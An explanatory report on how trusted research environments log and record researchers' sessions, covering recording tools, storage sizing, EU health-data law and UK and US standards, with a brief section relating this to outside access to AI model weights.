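# Session recording and activity logging of researchers in remote secure data environments

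## Remote secure data environments and the records they keep

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a controlled computer system in which approved researchers may analyse confidential data but not take it away. Health services, statistical offices and universities run TREs so that researchers can study records about real people. Most of these researchers work from their own premises, where the organisation that runs the TRE (the operator) cannot watch them. Many operators therefore log what researchers do inside the system, and some record whole sessions.

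Other names for TREs include data safe haven, secure data environment and virtual data enclave. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for SATRE, a British specification for building and running TREs, counts staff procedures and data-handling rules as part of a TRE, along with the computers.

*Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a researcher with access to a table that lists the age, medication and hospital admissions of 5,000 people. The researcher may work out and publish that people over 60 who take a certain drug were some percentage less likely to enter hospital with heart problems, but no individual's row ever leaves the trusted research environment (TRE).

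When a researcher asks to export a file, a member of staff reads it before it may leave the environment, a step called output checking. All 22 operators that Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed release tables and graphs only if each figure is based on enough people. Seven set the minimum at five people and two at ten, while eight vary it by study. Checkers also look for deliberately hidden data, such as white text on a white page. Two tables that are harmless separately can still reveal information about a person when compared. If one describes 26 patients and the next describes the same group with one more, the difference between them describes the added patient. None of the operators thought software could yet replace people at this work.

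### The Five Safes

Most British operators, and statistical offices in several other countries, organise their controls under five headings called the Five Safes. Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, date the framework to 2003 and to a practical problem, how to let researchers use the detailed records of the UK's Office for National Statistics. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) still applies the framework in its own TRE, the Secure Research Service, which had 868 active projects in July 2026. In its version the five are:

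- Safe people: the researchers have training and accreditation, and the operator trusts them to use the data properly.
- Safe projects: the research is ethical and valuable, and the public benefits from it.
- Safe settings: researchers can reach the data only through secure technology and from approved locations.
- Safe data: the operator removes identifying details before researchers get access.
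- Safe outputs: staff check results to make sure that they do not identify anyone.

The five work together, and an operator can relax one if it tightens another. Bailie and Gong compare a file that anyone may download with a secure enclave. Nobody vets the people who download the public file, so the statistical office must remove nearly everything revealing before release. In the enclave, the office vets people and projects and very tightly controls the setting, so it can show researchers much more detailed records.

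Logging falls under safe settings, where Bailie and Gong list compliance monitoring and automated auditing alongside firewalls and passwords. It is one of many controls, and a TRE that logs little may still be strict about whom it admits and what it releases. A low number of breaches is therefore weak evidence about a TRE's logs.

### Two ways of working remotely

Researchers usually work through a remote desktop, which runs on the operator's server while the researcher sees its screen and sends it keystrokes and mouse movements. The files stay on the server. Kavianpour and colleagues found that most operators give each user a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own share of memory and processing power. Operators also block internet access from inside the desktop and stop users from copying text to their own machine's clipboard. UK Data Service's *What is SecureLab* describes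 one such service, in which approved researchers connect from a desktop at their own organisation, a supervised Safe Room or a SafePod, one of several small secure rooms across the UK. They cannot download the data from any of these places.

A researcher on a remote desktop still reads individual records in plain text. *Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026), a specification for European health data, makes authorised users responsible for protecting whatever they display, because no technical measure can guarantee that they will. It also warns that if controls make the official route too cumbersome, researchers will be tempted to copy information down from the screen. Some people interviewed by Kavianpour and colleagues had a similar worry about screen captures, which they thought were difficult to detect.

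By contrast, OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on family doctors' records, runs researchers' code on the real records with no researcher present. According to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind the platform, researchers write their code on their own computers and test it on dummy data, which the platform generates at random. They then publish the code and submit it to the platform, which runs it inside the data centre. The researcher views the resulting summary tables and graphs in a closed area called Airlock. At least two trained people check any result that the researcher wants to take further.

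The Bennett Institute holds that patients can often be recognised even after their names are removed from records, so the safest course is to keep researchers from viewing the records at all. It adds that writing the analysis in advance improves the science, because researchers have less opportunity to adjust their methods after seeing the data. Lehväslaiho and colleagues argue that an environment for science has to leave room for open-ended research, since nobody can list beforehand every tool and step a study will need. Which method is more suitable depends partly on the kind of work. The OpenSAFELY pattern works well for a planned comparison of two drugs but is poorly suited to exploratory work on unfamiliar data.

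The choice also determines what record the operator gets. On OpenSAFELY, researchers can work with the real data only by submitting jobs, and the platform lists what each job does, who requested it and when on a public web page. The record of the research is therefore complete by default. On a remote desktop, a researcher may open files, sort them, run half an analysis and abandon it, and none of this is usably recorded unless the operator has arranged to capture it. Among the gaps that interviewees reported to Kavianpour and colleagues were audit trails without enough detail to show what researchers had done, so a study could drift from its approved purpose without anyone noticing.

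### Access logs, transfer logs and activity logs

Lehväslaiho and colleagues divide the records of a TRE into three kinds. Access logs record who connected to which service or dataset, and when. Transfer logs record what was moved into or out of the environment. Activity logs record what a user did inside, such as running commands and queries or opening files. They regard access and transfer logs as standard practice for any service that handles sensitive data, but they call activity logs highly contentious, on grounds of both privacy and usefulness.

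Activity logs vary widely in detail. *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that each entry give the time, the user, the program or command, and the result. It also advises operators to keep the details of a command as well as its name. For example, the name of a delete command doesn't show whether the user was deleting a personal file or trying to delete a log, which would be more serious.

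A session recording is the fullest form of activity log. It is a replayable record of a user's session, usually screen video or terminal text, sometimes with keystrokes. *AU-14 Session Audit*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls reproduced by Open Security Architecture, covers the ability to record, view, hear or log the content of a session, and treats this as an addition to ordinary event logging. One TRE in the interviews by Kavianpour and colleagues used session recordings to help detect misuse and could also monitor keystrokes.

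Suppose a researcher with permission to study heart drugs looks up a neighbour by filtering the table by age and district until one row remains, then reads it. The access log shows an authorised person opening an authorised dataset, and the transfer log shows nothing because no data moved. An activity log may contain the filter command if the researcher typed one. If the researcher used a menu instead, the log may contain only the file name, since programs with graphical menus can process data in memory and leave no meaningful trace, as Lehväslaiho and colleagues point out. A screen recording would show the row and how long it stayed in view, but not the researcher writing the details on paper.

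### What the logs are for

Operators keep logs for at least four reasons: to deter misuse, to stop it before it does harm, to detect it afterwards and to reconstruct what happened. People often call all four "monitoring", although a log that is good for one purpose can be useless for another.

A log can deter researchers only if they know it exists. According to a NIST bulletin, users are less likely to get around a security policy if they know that a log will record their actions. The bulletin includes no measurements to support this, but the reasoning is clear. It also implies that a log nobody reads can deter researchers for as long as they think somebody reads it.

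A recording alone cannot stop misuse; someone or something must notice the misuse while the session is still running and be able to interrupt it. NIST considered real-time human review almost never feasible on large systems because they produce too many records, though a reviewer might manage to follow a single user. Operators therefore rely on automatic warnings. The most advanced TREs that Kavianpour and colleagues describe send an alert when a file reaches the export point, giving the user's name, the time, and the file's name and size. Such an alert can catch a large export, but not a researcher who looks up a neighbour without moving any files.

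Detecting misuse afterwards requires log review, in which a person or a program reads the logs to look for it. NIST gives the example of a personnel office whose staff are all allowed to print the records they handle. In the logs, one employee prints far more than the others, which could be a sign that the person is selling data. Each printout was within the rules, so only the comparison raises suspicion. Reviewers therefore need to know what normal use looks like. This is harder to establish in a research project than in a personnel office, because an unusual query may be either misuse or a good research idea.

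Operators reconstruct events after someone discovers a problem, perhaps through a complaint or because data have turned up where they should not be. The log helps them establish who did what, in which order, and how much damage followed. NIST compares a log kept for this purpose to an insurance policy. Nobody needs to read it until something goes wrong, but it must be complete and protected from tampering, because an intruder may try to alter the entries. One operator told Kavianpour and colleagues that it planned to log activity for this use in the event of a breach. Most of the TREs in their study also keep a copy of everything that researchers export, so that staff can go back to a file if doubts arise later.

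An operator can truthfully tell data owners that it records every session even if nobody watches the video. Unwatched video is valuable for reconstructing what happened and may deter some people, but it cannot detect or stop misuse by itself. This is a considerable limitation for data that cannot be recovered once they leave the environment.

### Model weights

Some AI developers face a version of the problem that TREs exist to solve. Their confidential material is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Outside researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities mostly have what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers but cannot look inside. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie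 and colleagues, 2026) argues that deeper access would make such tests more reliable. Researchers who can examine a model's internal calculations, or retrain it to draw out hidden abilities, are less likely to judge a dangerous model safe, and governments and the public have more reason to trust their results. Companies hesitate because the weights are valuable, a leak is permanent, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a thief would get the model without doing the research. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards, which takes further training on relatively few examples, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The international report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but it also judged that present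 security may not hold against the most capable attackers.

Charnock and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the risk. In one, which resembles OpenSAFELY, researchers send requests through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. Another is an audit trail of who connected, which files they opened and what operations they ran, which is essentially a TRE's access log and activity log. TRE operators have already tried this kind of supervision on researchers working with data that they also had to protect. AI companies have yet to settle whether recording what outside researchers do would give enough assurance to let them work remotely on the weights themselves, and the TRE operators' experience bears on that question.

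## How screens, keystrokes, commands and file access are recorded

A researcher's work on a remote desktop passes through several layers of software, and an operator can record activity at each one. The remote desktop software transmits the screen image and keystrokes, the operating system starts programs and opens files, and a database may answer queries. If the secure environment runs on a commercial cloud, another layer manages notebooks, storage and permissions. Records from one layer can miss actions that are obvious in another.

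TREs rarely explain in public how they record researchers' activity. *Better, Broader, Safer* (2022), the UK government's review of health data led by Ben Goldacre, found that most TREs had little or no technical documentation beyond publicity material and slides. The manuals for recording software are much more detailed. They show what an operator could record with ordinary tools, but not which features any particular TRE has turned on.

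### Screen video

Citrix sells remote desktop software with an optional recording system. According to the system's manual, *Session Recording 2603* (2026), the operator installs a program called an agent on every machine that hosts desktops. When a user starts a session, the agent contacts a separate recording server, which checks the session against the operator's policy. The policy can specify particular users, applications, machines or network addresses. If it calls for recording, the agent captures screen changes, mouse activity and the visible results of the user's typing.

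The default policy records nobody, and a rule that exempts a user overrides any rule that would record them. Operators can record with or without telling users. The standard notice advises users who object to close the desktop. A stricter setting requires users to accept the notice before continuing, and ends the session of anyone who refuses.

An operator can also start recording the screen only when a chosen event occurs, which Citrix (2022) calls dynamic recording. Administrators choose the events, such as file transfers or changes to Windows settings, and the response to each. When the agent detects one of these events, it can start recording the screen or email the administrators.

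A remote desktop sends the user's computer a stream of data from which to draw the screen. The agent copies that stream almost unchanged instead of making a conventional video, as Citrix's *Scalability considerations* explains. The player redraws the session from the copy, so text stays as sharp as it was for the user and the files stay small. The agent leaves out parts of the stream that a player could not display, including data sent to printers. Operators can shrink the files further with lossy compression, but this blurs small text.

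Hours of footage are hard to use without an index. Citrix's *Log events* lists actions that the software can tag as it records, and the details stored with each:

- When a program starts, the tag contains its full command line, which often includes the name of the file it is to open.
- When a window comes to the front, the tag contains the program's name, the window's title and the process number.
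- When the user visits a web page, the tag contains the browser, the address and the page title.
- When the user copies text, the tag contains the program and window title. It leaves out the text itself unless the operator changes a setting.

A reviewer can search many recordings for an event and jump to it in the player, where a yellow dot marks it on the timeline. The software also tags when files are created, renamed, moved or deleted in folders the operator has chosen to watch. A newer list of events, in Citrix's *Configure event detection policies*, adds printing and pop-up windows. Neither list includes opening a file to read it, so a reviewer would have to infer that from a command line or a window title.

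The system stores recordings on the recording server, where users cannot access them. After installation, nobody can play recordings until an administrator grants someone permission, and the system can keep a separate log of administrators' actions. The server can digitally sign each recording, which makes later tampering easier to detect, but Citrix leaves signing off by default. Citrix warns that the product is not designed to collect evidence for legal proceedings, although an organisation may use it alongside other evidence.

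A recording can also be incomplete because the network or the recording server falls behind. The data then wait in a queue, and by default the server discards any piece that takes more than two hours to arrive. The damaged file plays only up to the first gap. The user's session continues throughout, because Citrix gives priority to keeping desktops running smoothly. That is reasonable for an office, but a TRE that has promised data owners a complete record might prefer the session to stop.

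### Keystrokes and passwords

A keystroke log lists the keys a user pressed and when. Apache Guacamole, a free gateway for using remote desktops in a web browser, can store one inside its screen recordings. According to its *Configuring Guacamole*, keystrokes are left out unless the operator chooses to include them. If they are included, a companion program turns them into a readable text file. The operator can also leave out the screen images and keep only what the user typed and clicked.

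Reviewers can play these recordings in a browser, even while the session is running. Apache Guacamole's *Viewing session recordings in-browser* describes a searchable list of key presses beside the picture, and a chart over the progress bar showing when the user typed most and when the screen changed most. The gateway keeps the files in a directory on its own server, separate from the desktop, so even a researcher with full control of the desktop could not edit them. Anyone with permission to view a connection's history can also play its recordings, so the operator has to restrict that permission.

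Keystroke logs are more intrusive than screen recordings in that they can capture passwords. A password box normally displays dots, so a screen recording shows only dots, but a keystroke log contains the password itself, which anyone reading the log could use. The simplest protection is not to store what people type. FreeIPA's *Session Recording*, a design document from an open-source project for managing user accounts on Linux, gives an example in which the system records everything a terminal displays but nothing the user types, to avoid storing passwords. Citrix's product similarly captures only the visible result of typing.

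Operators can also blank out part of a recording. In Citrix's system, an authorised program can pause the recording while sensitive information is on screen, and the player displays a message in place of the missing period. An operator can instead cover a chosen application with a plain block of colour. Both methods protect the user but leave a gap in the record, so it matters who can trigger them.

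Some TREs log keystrokes. According to the UK government review, the ONS Secure Research Service records keystrokes and mouse movements, and its staff check these logs when someone raises a concern.

### Terminal sessions

Many researchers work in a terminal, a window in which they type commands and read the replies as text. Recording a terminal is much easier than recording a full desktop because the session is already text. Apache Guacamole saves the session as two files, one with everything that appeared in the terminal and one with the timing, so that a standard program can replay it at its original speed. A reviewer can also search the text for a file name or a command.

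The FreeIPA design records sessions from inside the machine. When a user logs in, the system starts a recording program instead of the shell, the program that normally reads the user's commands. The recorder then starts the real shell and relays everything that passes between the shell and the user. It sends what it records as structured messages to the system's logging service, which forwards them to a central server where auditors can search by user or machine. The designers wanted to prevent users from stopping the recording without leaving evidence that they had tried.

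If a researcher runs a saved script, the terminal record may contain only one line with the script's name, so a reviewer needs the script itself to know what it did. The terminal record also does not cover graphical programs in other windows. FreeIPA leaves graphical sessions to other recording tools.

### Operating-system audit records

Programs can open files and start other programs only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the kernel is a good place to log these actions. On Linux, an administrator can write rules that make the kernel log every attempt to read, write or run certain files, or to change their permissions. Another rule can log every program that starts, along with its command line. A typical entry gives the time, the user, the process, the file or command, and whether the attempt succeeded.

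Unlike a terminal recording, this kind of log covers graphical programs, because they also open files through the kernel. It records what a script does after it starts, including each file it opens and each other program it runs. But one click can make a program open dozens of files unrelated to the research, such as fonts and settings, so administrators have to keep the log manageable by limiting the rules to the folders and users that matter.

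The audit service writes its entries to a protected file on the machine, and a collector can forward copies to a central server that the researcher cannot reach. On systems with very strict security, administrators lock the audit rules so nobody can add to them while the machine is running. For a later version, FreeIPA planned a viewer that would combine these entries with terminal recordings. A reviewer would pause the replay at a command and see, from the audit log, the files and network connections it had used.

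### Database queries and platform logs

A database can log the exact text of every query researchers run. Verily Workbench, a cloud platform for biomedical research, keeps such logs. According to Verily's *Activity logs for organizations in Workbench*, each entry includes the time, the user's email address, the workspace and details of the operation. For a query, the details include its full text and whether it succeeded. For a file in cloud storage, they include the file's name and the operation performed on it. Verily deletes these entries after two years.

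A query specifies exactly which rows and columns a researcher asked for. The log entry doesn't need to contain the results, because a reviewer with access to the same data can run the query again. But if the researcher first loads a whole table into another program, the database logs only one broad query and not the analysis that follows.

Verily keeps a second set of logs about the platform itself. They record who created, copied, changed or deleted a workspace, a storage area or a notebook (a document that mixes code with its results), and when. They also record changes to users' roles and group membership. For a notebook, they record the creation of its virtual machine but not the calculations researchers run on it. The logs are used for management as much as for security, since many of the sample questions in the documentation are about usage, such as how many workspaces an organisation's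 users have created.

Both sets of logs are in central tables outside the researchers' workspaces, with separate tables for each organisation. The organisation's administrators read them with database queries. Software can also read such logs, and automatic egress alerts warn staff at the US health research programme All of Us when unusual amounts of data seem to be leaving.

### One session in six records

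Suppose a database holds a table of 5,000 hospital patients. A researcher opens the table in a graphical statistics program on a remote desktop, then uses the program's menus to keep only women over 90 from one district, which leaves four patients. The researcher prints the four rows to a file inside the TRE and fills in a web form to request its export. The table below applies if the operator has turned on every kind of record described above.

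| Record | Opens the table | Filters it to four patients | Prints the rows | Requests an export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen recording with event tags | Picture of the table; tag with the program's command line and window title | Picture of the menu choices and the four rows; no tag | Picture of the print window; tag with the printed file's location | Picture of the form; tag with its web address and title |
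| Keystroke log | Little, if the researcher uses the mouse | The number 90 and the district's name, if typed | A keyboard shortcut, if used | The reasons typed into the form |
| Terminal recording | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Operating-system audit | Start of the program and the files it reads | Nothing | Creation of the new file | The browser reading the file to upload it |
| Database query log | Query for the whole table, with user and time | Nothing, if the program filters its own copy | Nothing | Nothing |
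| Platform log | The workspace and notebook or virtual machine in use, if newly created | Nothing | Nothing | Arrival of the file in cloud storage, if the export area is there |

Most of these records cover the beginning and end of the session reasonably well. The filter is the step that matters most for privacy, and only the screen recording shows all of it. The keystroke log might contain "90" and a place name, but without the screen recording a reviewer could not tell whether the researcher had typed them into a filter or a note.

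If the researcher had done the same work by typing commands, the terminal recording would contain the full filter and any rows displayed. The database log would also contain the filter if the command sent a new query. The case for recording video therefore depends largely on how many researchers use menus.

A screen recording leaves out the data sent to the printer, so the printed file is useful as a second piece of evidence. Citrix's *What's new history* says that the software can log the full path of each printed file. In a later version, reviewers can open the file from within the replay, so they could read the four rows even if the rows had scrolled past too quickly on screen.

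A reviewer could not tell from any of the records whether the researcher was looking for a relative or checking ages that seemed wrong. To find out, the reviewer would have to compare the session with the approved project and perhaps ask the researcher.

### How much storage video needs

Storage needs depend mostly on the number of hours recorded and how the software encodes the picture. For example, if a TRE has 300 researchers who each spend 15 hours a week on a remote desktop, it records 4,500 hours a week. At 0.5 megabits per second, an hour of video takes 0.5 × 3,600 ÷ 8 = 225 megabytes (MB), so a week takes about 1 terabyte (TB) and a year about 53 TB.

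Published planning figures differ widely from this assumption. Citrix bases its storage advice on files of about 6 to 10 MB an hour, which are this small because it saves drawing data instead of video. Broadcom's *Sizing recommendations for PAM session recording storage file system* suggests about 0.5 MB a minute for a remote desktop and a hundredth of that for a terminal, but warns that needs vary between customers. Akeyless' *Storage and Recording Capacity* suggests 150 MB to 1.5 gigabytes (GB) an hour for encoded video of a remote desktop, with the higher figure for screens that change a lot.

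| Basis for the estimate | MB per hour | Storage for 4,500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, terminal | 0.3 | 1.4 GB |
| Citrix, remote desktop | 6–10 | 27–45 GB |
| Broadcom, remote desktop | 30 | 135 GB |
| Illustrative assumption | 225 | 1 TB |
| Akeyless, remote desktop | 150–1,500 | 0.7–6.8 TB |

Even the largest of these weekly totals fits on a few ordinary hard disks. The load on the servers is also modest. If the 4,500 hours are spread evenly over a 40-hour week, about 113 sessions run at once, and at 10 MB an hour they produce about 2.5 megabits per second. Citrix estimates that a typical recording server can process 5 megabits per second and advises running it at no more than half that rate, so one server and a spare would be enough. Recording also reduces the number of users each desktop server can support by 1 to 5 per cent. Storage is therefore unlikely to stop an operator from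 recording everyone, but watching 4,500 hours of video every week would take a great deal of work.

Keeping recordings for longer increases the storage needed. Citrix bases its sizing advice on keeping each file for one month, whereas Verily keeps its cloud audit logs for two years. Under the illustrative assumption, two years of video would take about 105 TB. An operator that keeps video for only a month could not replay a session if someone reported misuse three months later, though it might still have the smaller text logs.

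Screen recording also creates a privacy risk, because a video of a researcher reading patient records is a copy of those records. It may show details that no checker would allow out of the TRE, so the operator has to protect the recordings as carefully as the original data.

### Logging code instead of sessions

Goldacre's review for the UK government argues against relying on desktop recordings. On a remote desktop, it says, an operator can at most keep keystrokes, mouse movements or a video, and people can review these only slowly and by hand. The review compares logs of keys and mouse movements to the footprints that dancers leave on a stage after a ballet, because it would be very hard to reconstruct the dance from them.

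The alternative is to make researchers work through scripts. A script is a set of written instructions for selecting data, combining them and calculating results. According to the review, operators of script-based TREs can keep informative logs of all activity and can more easily prevent or detect misuse. Scripts are also more practical to review than video, because a reviewer can search thousands of them for a particular variable in seconds, compare two versions of an analysis, or rerun a script to check its result.

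OpenSAFELY takes this approach furthest. Its researchers never handle the real records directly, so the code that ran is the log of what they did. At the time of the review, the platform ran code across the full family-doctor records of 58 million patients. It kept a public list of jobs and automatically published the code when the results came out. Researchers also had to prepare their data with standard tools, so most scripts had a similar structure and were easier for others to read.

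In the example of the four patients, an OpenSAFELY researcher would have to write the age, sex and district into a script, so the log would contain the full filter. The researcher would have no rows on the screen to print, and a result about four people would still have to pass output checking before release.

Code need not contain patients' details, so outsiders can read it too. The review recommends that every TRE handling UK government health data publish logs of all activity to build public trust. An operator could publish code from a script-based TRE for this purpose, but not video that shows patients' medical records. Code from a remote desktop needs more care, since researchers write it while looking at real data and may accidentally copy a detail into it.

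Goldacre also directs the Oxford institute behind OpenSAFELY, so his review is not a neutral comparison. Part of its argument is also dated, because event tags already let reviewers search recordings for some actions, and Citrix now offers an AI feature that analyses recordings so that staff need not watch hours of video. But such software has to infer from images what a researcher did, whereas a script contains the exact commands. A wrong inference could hide misuse or cast suspicion on an innocent researcher.

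Working through scripts requires deeper programming skills, and researchers can't use familiar tools such as Excel or Tableau in the usual way. Technical teams told the review that they had built powerful general-purpose environments for health data in England that experienced epidemiologists were unable to use. These researchers could write statistical code but had less experience of the software engineering that very large datasets require. A TRE therefore has to provide ready-made code, training and support, which take time and money to develop.

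Mistakes are also harder to find when researchers can't see the data. If a script fails because one hospital entered dates in an unusual format, a researcher on a remote desktop can look at the rows and see the problem at once. A researcher on OpenSAFELY writes the script using dummy data, which may not include that format, so they might need several attempts to find the problem.

For these reasons the review recommends keeping remote desktops for people who need them, alongside script-based systems. The two can also be combined, with a script producing a smaller, less revealing dataset that researchers then explore on a desktop. The operator gets a clear log of how the dataset was made, and the desktop work, which is harder to log, poses less risk.

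### What the records cannot see

All these records cover only activity on the computer, so they do not show whether someone photographed the screen. The logs identify the account in use, but they cannot show whether the approved researcher was at the keyboard or who else was in the room. Supervised rooms address these problems better than any software on the server can.

The main gap in recording activity inside the computer is the work that graphical programs do in memory. A video shows what appears on the screen but not the calculations in between, and a reviewer cannot tell from it which of the 40 rows on a page the researcher was reading.

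## What laws, standards and terms of use require

Recording software can capture far more than any rule requires an operator to keep. An operator's duties come from the law, the standards it has adopted and its agreements with data owners. Many of these rules require operators to keep logs, but fewer require them to read the logs. A trusted research environment could comply with a retention rule by storing every log-in record on a locked server for a year and deleting it on time, without anyone reading the records. Nobody would then notice an account that connected at 3 a.m. every night from an unfamiliar address.

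An audit doesn't necessarily fill this gap, because an auditor may check that the logging service is running and that only authorized staff can open the log files, without looking at what any researcher did.

### The European definition

The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 uses the term "secure processing environment" for a TRE. Its definition, which Lehväslaiho and colleagues reproduce in full, covers both the computers and the organisational arrangements around them. Together these must let the provider "determine and supervise all data processing actions", including displaying, saving and exporting records.

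Displaying records counts as a processing action, so the provider must have some control over what researchers see on screen. It could do this without recording the screen, for example by showing researchers no individual records, as OpenSAFELY does. The definition doesn't specify what to log, how long to keep the logs or who should read them.

The health data law discussed below borrows this definition from the Data Governance Act, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197*. A European Commission proposal would repeal that act, according to the proposal's title as printed in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)*. National delegations had until 27 February 2026 to comment. If the act is repealed, the definition would need to be moved to another law, but the duty to log health research has its own legal basis.

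### Article 73 of the health data regulation

Under the European Health Data Space Regulation, (EU) 2025/327, national authorities called health data access bodies decide who may use health records for research. Researchers with a permit may work on the records only in a secure processing environment. Article 73 lists six security measures for these environments, one of which is to keep "identifiable logs of access to and activities in the secure processing environment". Lehväslaiho and colleagues take "identifiable" to mean that every entry must identify the person who acted.

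Operators must keep the logs for as long as it takes "to verify and audit all processing operations", and must keep access logs for at least one year. This minimum doesn't cover activity logs, so operators have to work out how long to keep those. Lehväslaiho and colleagues apply the one-year minimum to all logs in one requirement, but only to logs of user access in a more detailed one, which is closer to the regulation's wording.

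Article 73 doesn't define "activities" or mention video or keystrokes. An operator might log every command, or only the start and end of each analysis. The stated purpose, to verify and audit all processing operations, suggests recording more than log-ins and file transfers. Screen video or a complete record of the code that researchers ran could serve this purpose.

The article is also vague about whether anyone must read the logs. Operators must monitor their security measures, and health data access bodies must arrange regular audits, some of them by third parties, and correct any weaknesses. Neither duty clearly requires anyone to read the record of what a particular researcher did. The article is more explicit about exports. Health data access bodies "shall review" the data in a download request, so that researchers can take out only non-personal data. A duty to read the logs is arguably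 implied, since there is little point in keeping logs for verification if nobody checks them, but the article would still leave open who should read them and how often.

Article 68 requires operators to delete the health data in the environment within six months after a permit expires. Operators can keep access logs longer because the logs need to contain only names, times and datasets. A video of someone reading patient records contains health data, but the article doesn't address whether the deadline applies to a video stored on a separate recording server. Lehväslaiho and colleagues would apply it to backups and redundant copies, and a recording is arguably another copy. If the deadline does apply, an operator might have to delete the video before an auditor has seen it.

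These duties do not yet apply to most research. According to Chambers' *Final EHDS Regulation Adopted*, the rules on research use will apply to most kinds of health data from March 2029 and to the rest, such as genomic data, from March 2031.

### The implementing act

Article 73 also requires the Commission to set detailed, binding rules for secure processing environments by 26 March 2027, in an implementing act. The act could specify which activities to log, who reads the logs and how often.

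A committee of national representatives votes on such acts. In *EHDS-asetukseen liittyvä komiteatyö*, Komulainen (2026), one of the committee's Finnish members, counted 28 acts for it to decide. The committee provisionally planned to handle 18 of them by the March 2027 deadline. During 2025 it worked on six, none under Article 73. Its discussions and working drafts are not public, although the Commission opens some drafts for comment before a vote.

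In October 2026, ICT&health's *EHDS* reported that the Commission had published the first three acts with substantive rules. They cover exchanging records between countries, identifying patients and medical staff, and describing datasets. A draft on HealthData@EU, the network that will link the national authorities, was open for comment during September, according to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026). None of the four is the act on secure processing environments. Until that act is in force, operators can plan only from the general wording of Article 73.

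### The TEHDAS2 specification

The technical specification by Lehväslaiho and colleagues is meant to help the Commission write the missing act. TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project to prepare for the health data regulation, produced the specification and describes it as non-binding, so its many uses of "MUST" are recommendations.

Its general rule on logging, SPER-8, requires operators to log and monitor "user accesses and data transfers". The rule leaves out activity logs, which the authors consider invasive and of little use. An operator that followed only SPER-8 would therefore probably fall short of Article 73, which also requires a log of activities. SPER-8 goes further than Article 73 on monitoring, since an operator that stored its logs unread would break the rule.

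A later chapter, specific to the health data regulation, partly closes the gap. It sets out a minimum list of events to log:

- users logging in and gaining access to health data
- data entering the environment, and data or results leaving it
- administrators changing access rights or the availability of data.

Another requirement in the same chapter adds data processing to the key actions that logs should cover. Operators must also avoid collecting details of users' behaviour that aren't needed for audits or for detecting misuse. A log of database queries could probably meet both conditions. Continuous video of every researcher would be harder to justify, because most of it would show ordinary work.

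Lehväslaiho and colleagues base log review on ISO/IEC 27002, an international guide to security controls. As they summarise it, organisations should review their logs regularly for anomalies and unauthorised access, but they don't set an interval. They propose that the operator do the basic monitoring, judge how serious an incident is and pass significant findings to the health data access body, which would then take charge. They want the implementing act to specify this division of labour so that it doesn't vary between permits.

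They set a minimum of one year for keeping access logs but recommend five, to help auditors. They also recommend an internal audit at least once a year and an external one at least once every three years. If an operator deletes its logs after a year, an external auditor who comes every three years will see only the most recent year of activity. Five years of logs would cover the whole period since the previous visit.

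The specification also recommends that operators send a first warning within 24 hours of detecting a security incident, details within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the incident. Because the first two periods start at detection, an operator that rarely reads its logs could meet both deadlines while reporting a breach that began months earlier.

### British standards and accreditation

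SATRE, the British specification for TREs, divides its statements into mandatory, recommended and optional ones. They appear next to one operator's answers in SATRE's *Health Informatics Centre Trusted Research Environment (HIC-TRE), University of Dundee*. Several of its mandatory rules on information governance affect logs:

- Each user must have a unique logon, and the operator should be able to trace the user's records across the whole TRE, including training and contracts.
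- At the end of a project, the operator must follow a standard closing process, which includes archiving log data.
- The operator must audit its own organisation against the standards that apply to it, and report the results to the bodies concerned.

The first rule makes logs useful as evidence, since a shared account would leave it unclear who had acted. The second requires operators to archive logs but does not specify a number of years. The audit rule concerns whether the organisation follows its procedures, so an operator could satisfy it without examining individual sessions. SATRE also recommends, but does not require, regular reports to managers on security incidents and audit findings.

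Operators often meet such rules through other standards. The Dundee operator cites ISO 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, for many of the governance statements. One of the standard's controls is that an organisation should produce, store, protect and analyse logs. A person or program has to read logs to analyse them, so a certified operator may have a duty to read its logs even where SATRE doesn't include one explicitly. But organisations can exclude a control if they justify the exclusion in a document called a statement of applicability. A data owner who wants to know whether an operator has adopted the logging control therefore needs to see that document as well as the certificate.

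The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 allows public authorities to share data that no longer identify anyone for research, provided that the UK Statistics Authority has accredited the researchers, the project and the organisations that process the data. The Act leaves the conditions to the Authority, so it does not specify which events to log, how long to keep the logs or when to review them.

The conditions still have some force, because an operator that loses accreditation can no longer process data under these powers. The arrangement is slightly awkward for the ONS, which is the Authority's executive office and also runs an accredited TRE. An independent panel oversees the process.

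### US federal controls

The US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, separates log review from session recording. Control AU-6 requires an organisation to review and analyse its audit records for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity, report what it finds to named staff, and adjust the amount of review when the risk changes. A program may do part of the review.

The control leaves some details to the organisation, including how often to review logs and what counts as unusual. A TRE could commit to reviewing its logs every day or every six months. Sometimes an outside body sets these details instead. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, requires reviews at least once a week.

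Under AU-14, which covers session audit, the organisation decides who may record or watch users and in what circumstances, and must consult lawyers when setting this up. The accompanying guidance advises turning session audit on in well-defined situations, such as suspicion of a particular person, because it can slow systems down and intrude on privacy. An organisation could therefore adopt AU-14 without routinely recording anyone.

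NIST's standard sets of controls for systems with low, moderate and high security needs all include AU-6, which requires log review, but none includes AU-14, which covers session recording. A federal system could therefore meet even the strictest set without being able to record sessions. A separate control requires systems to tell users, before they log in, that the organisation may monitor, record and audit what they do. Another requires organisations to set a retention period for audit records and keep to it.

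### What the ONS tells researchers

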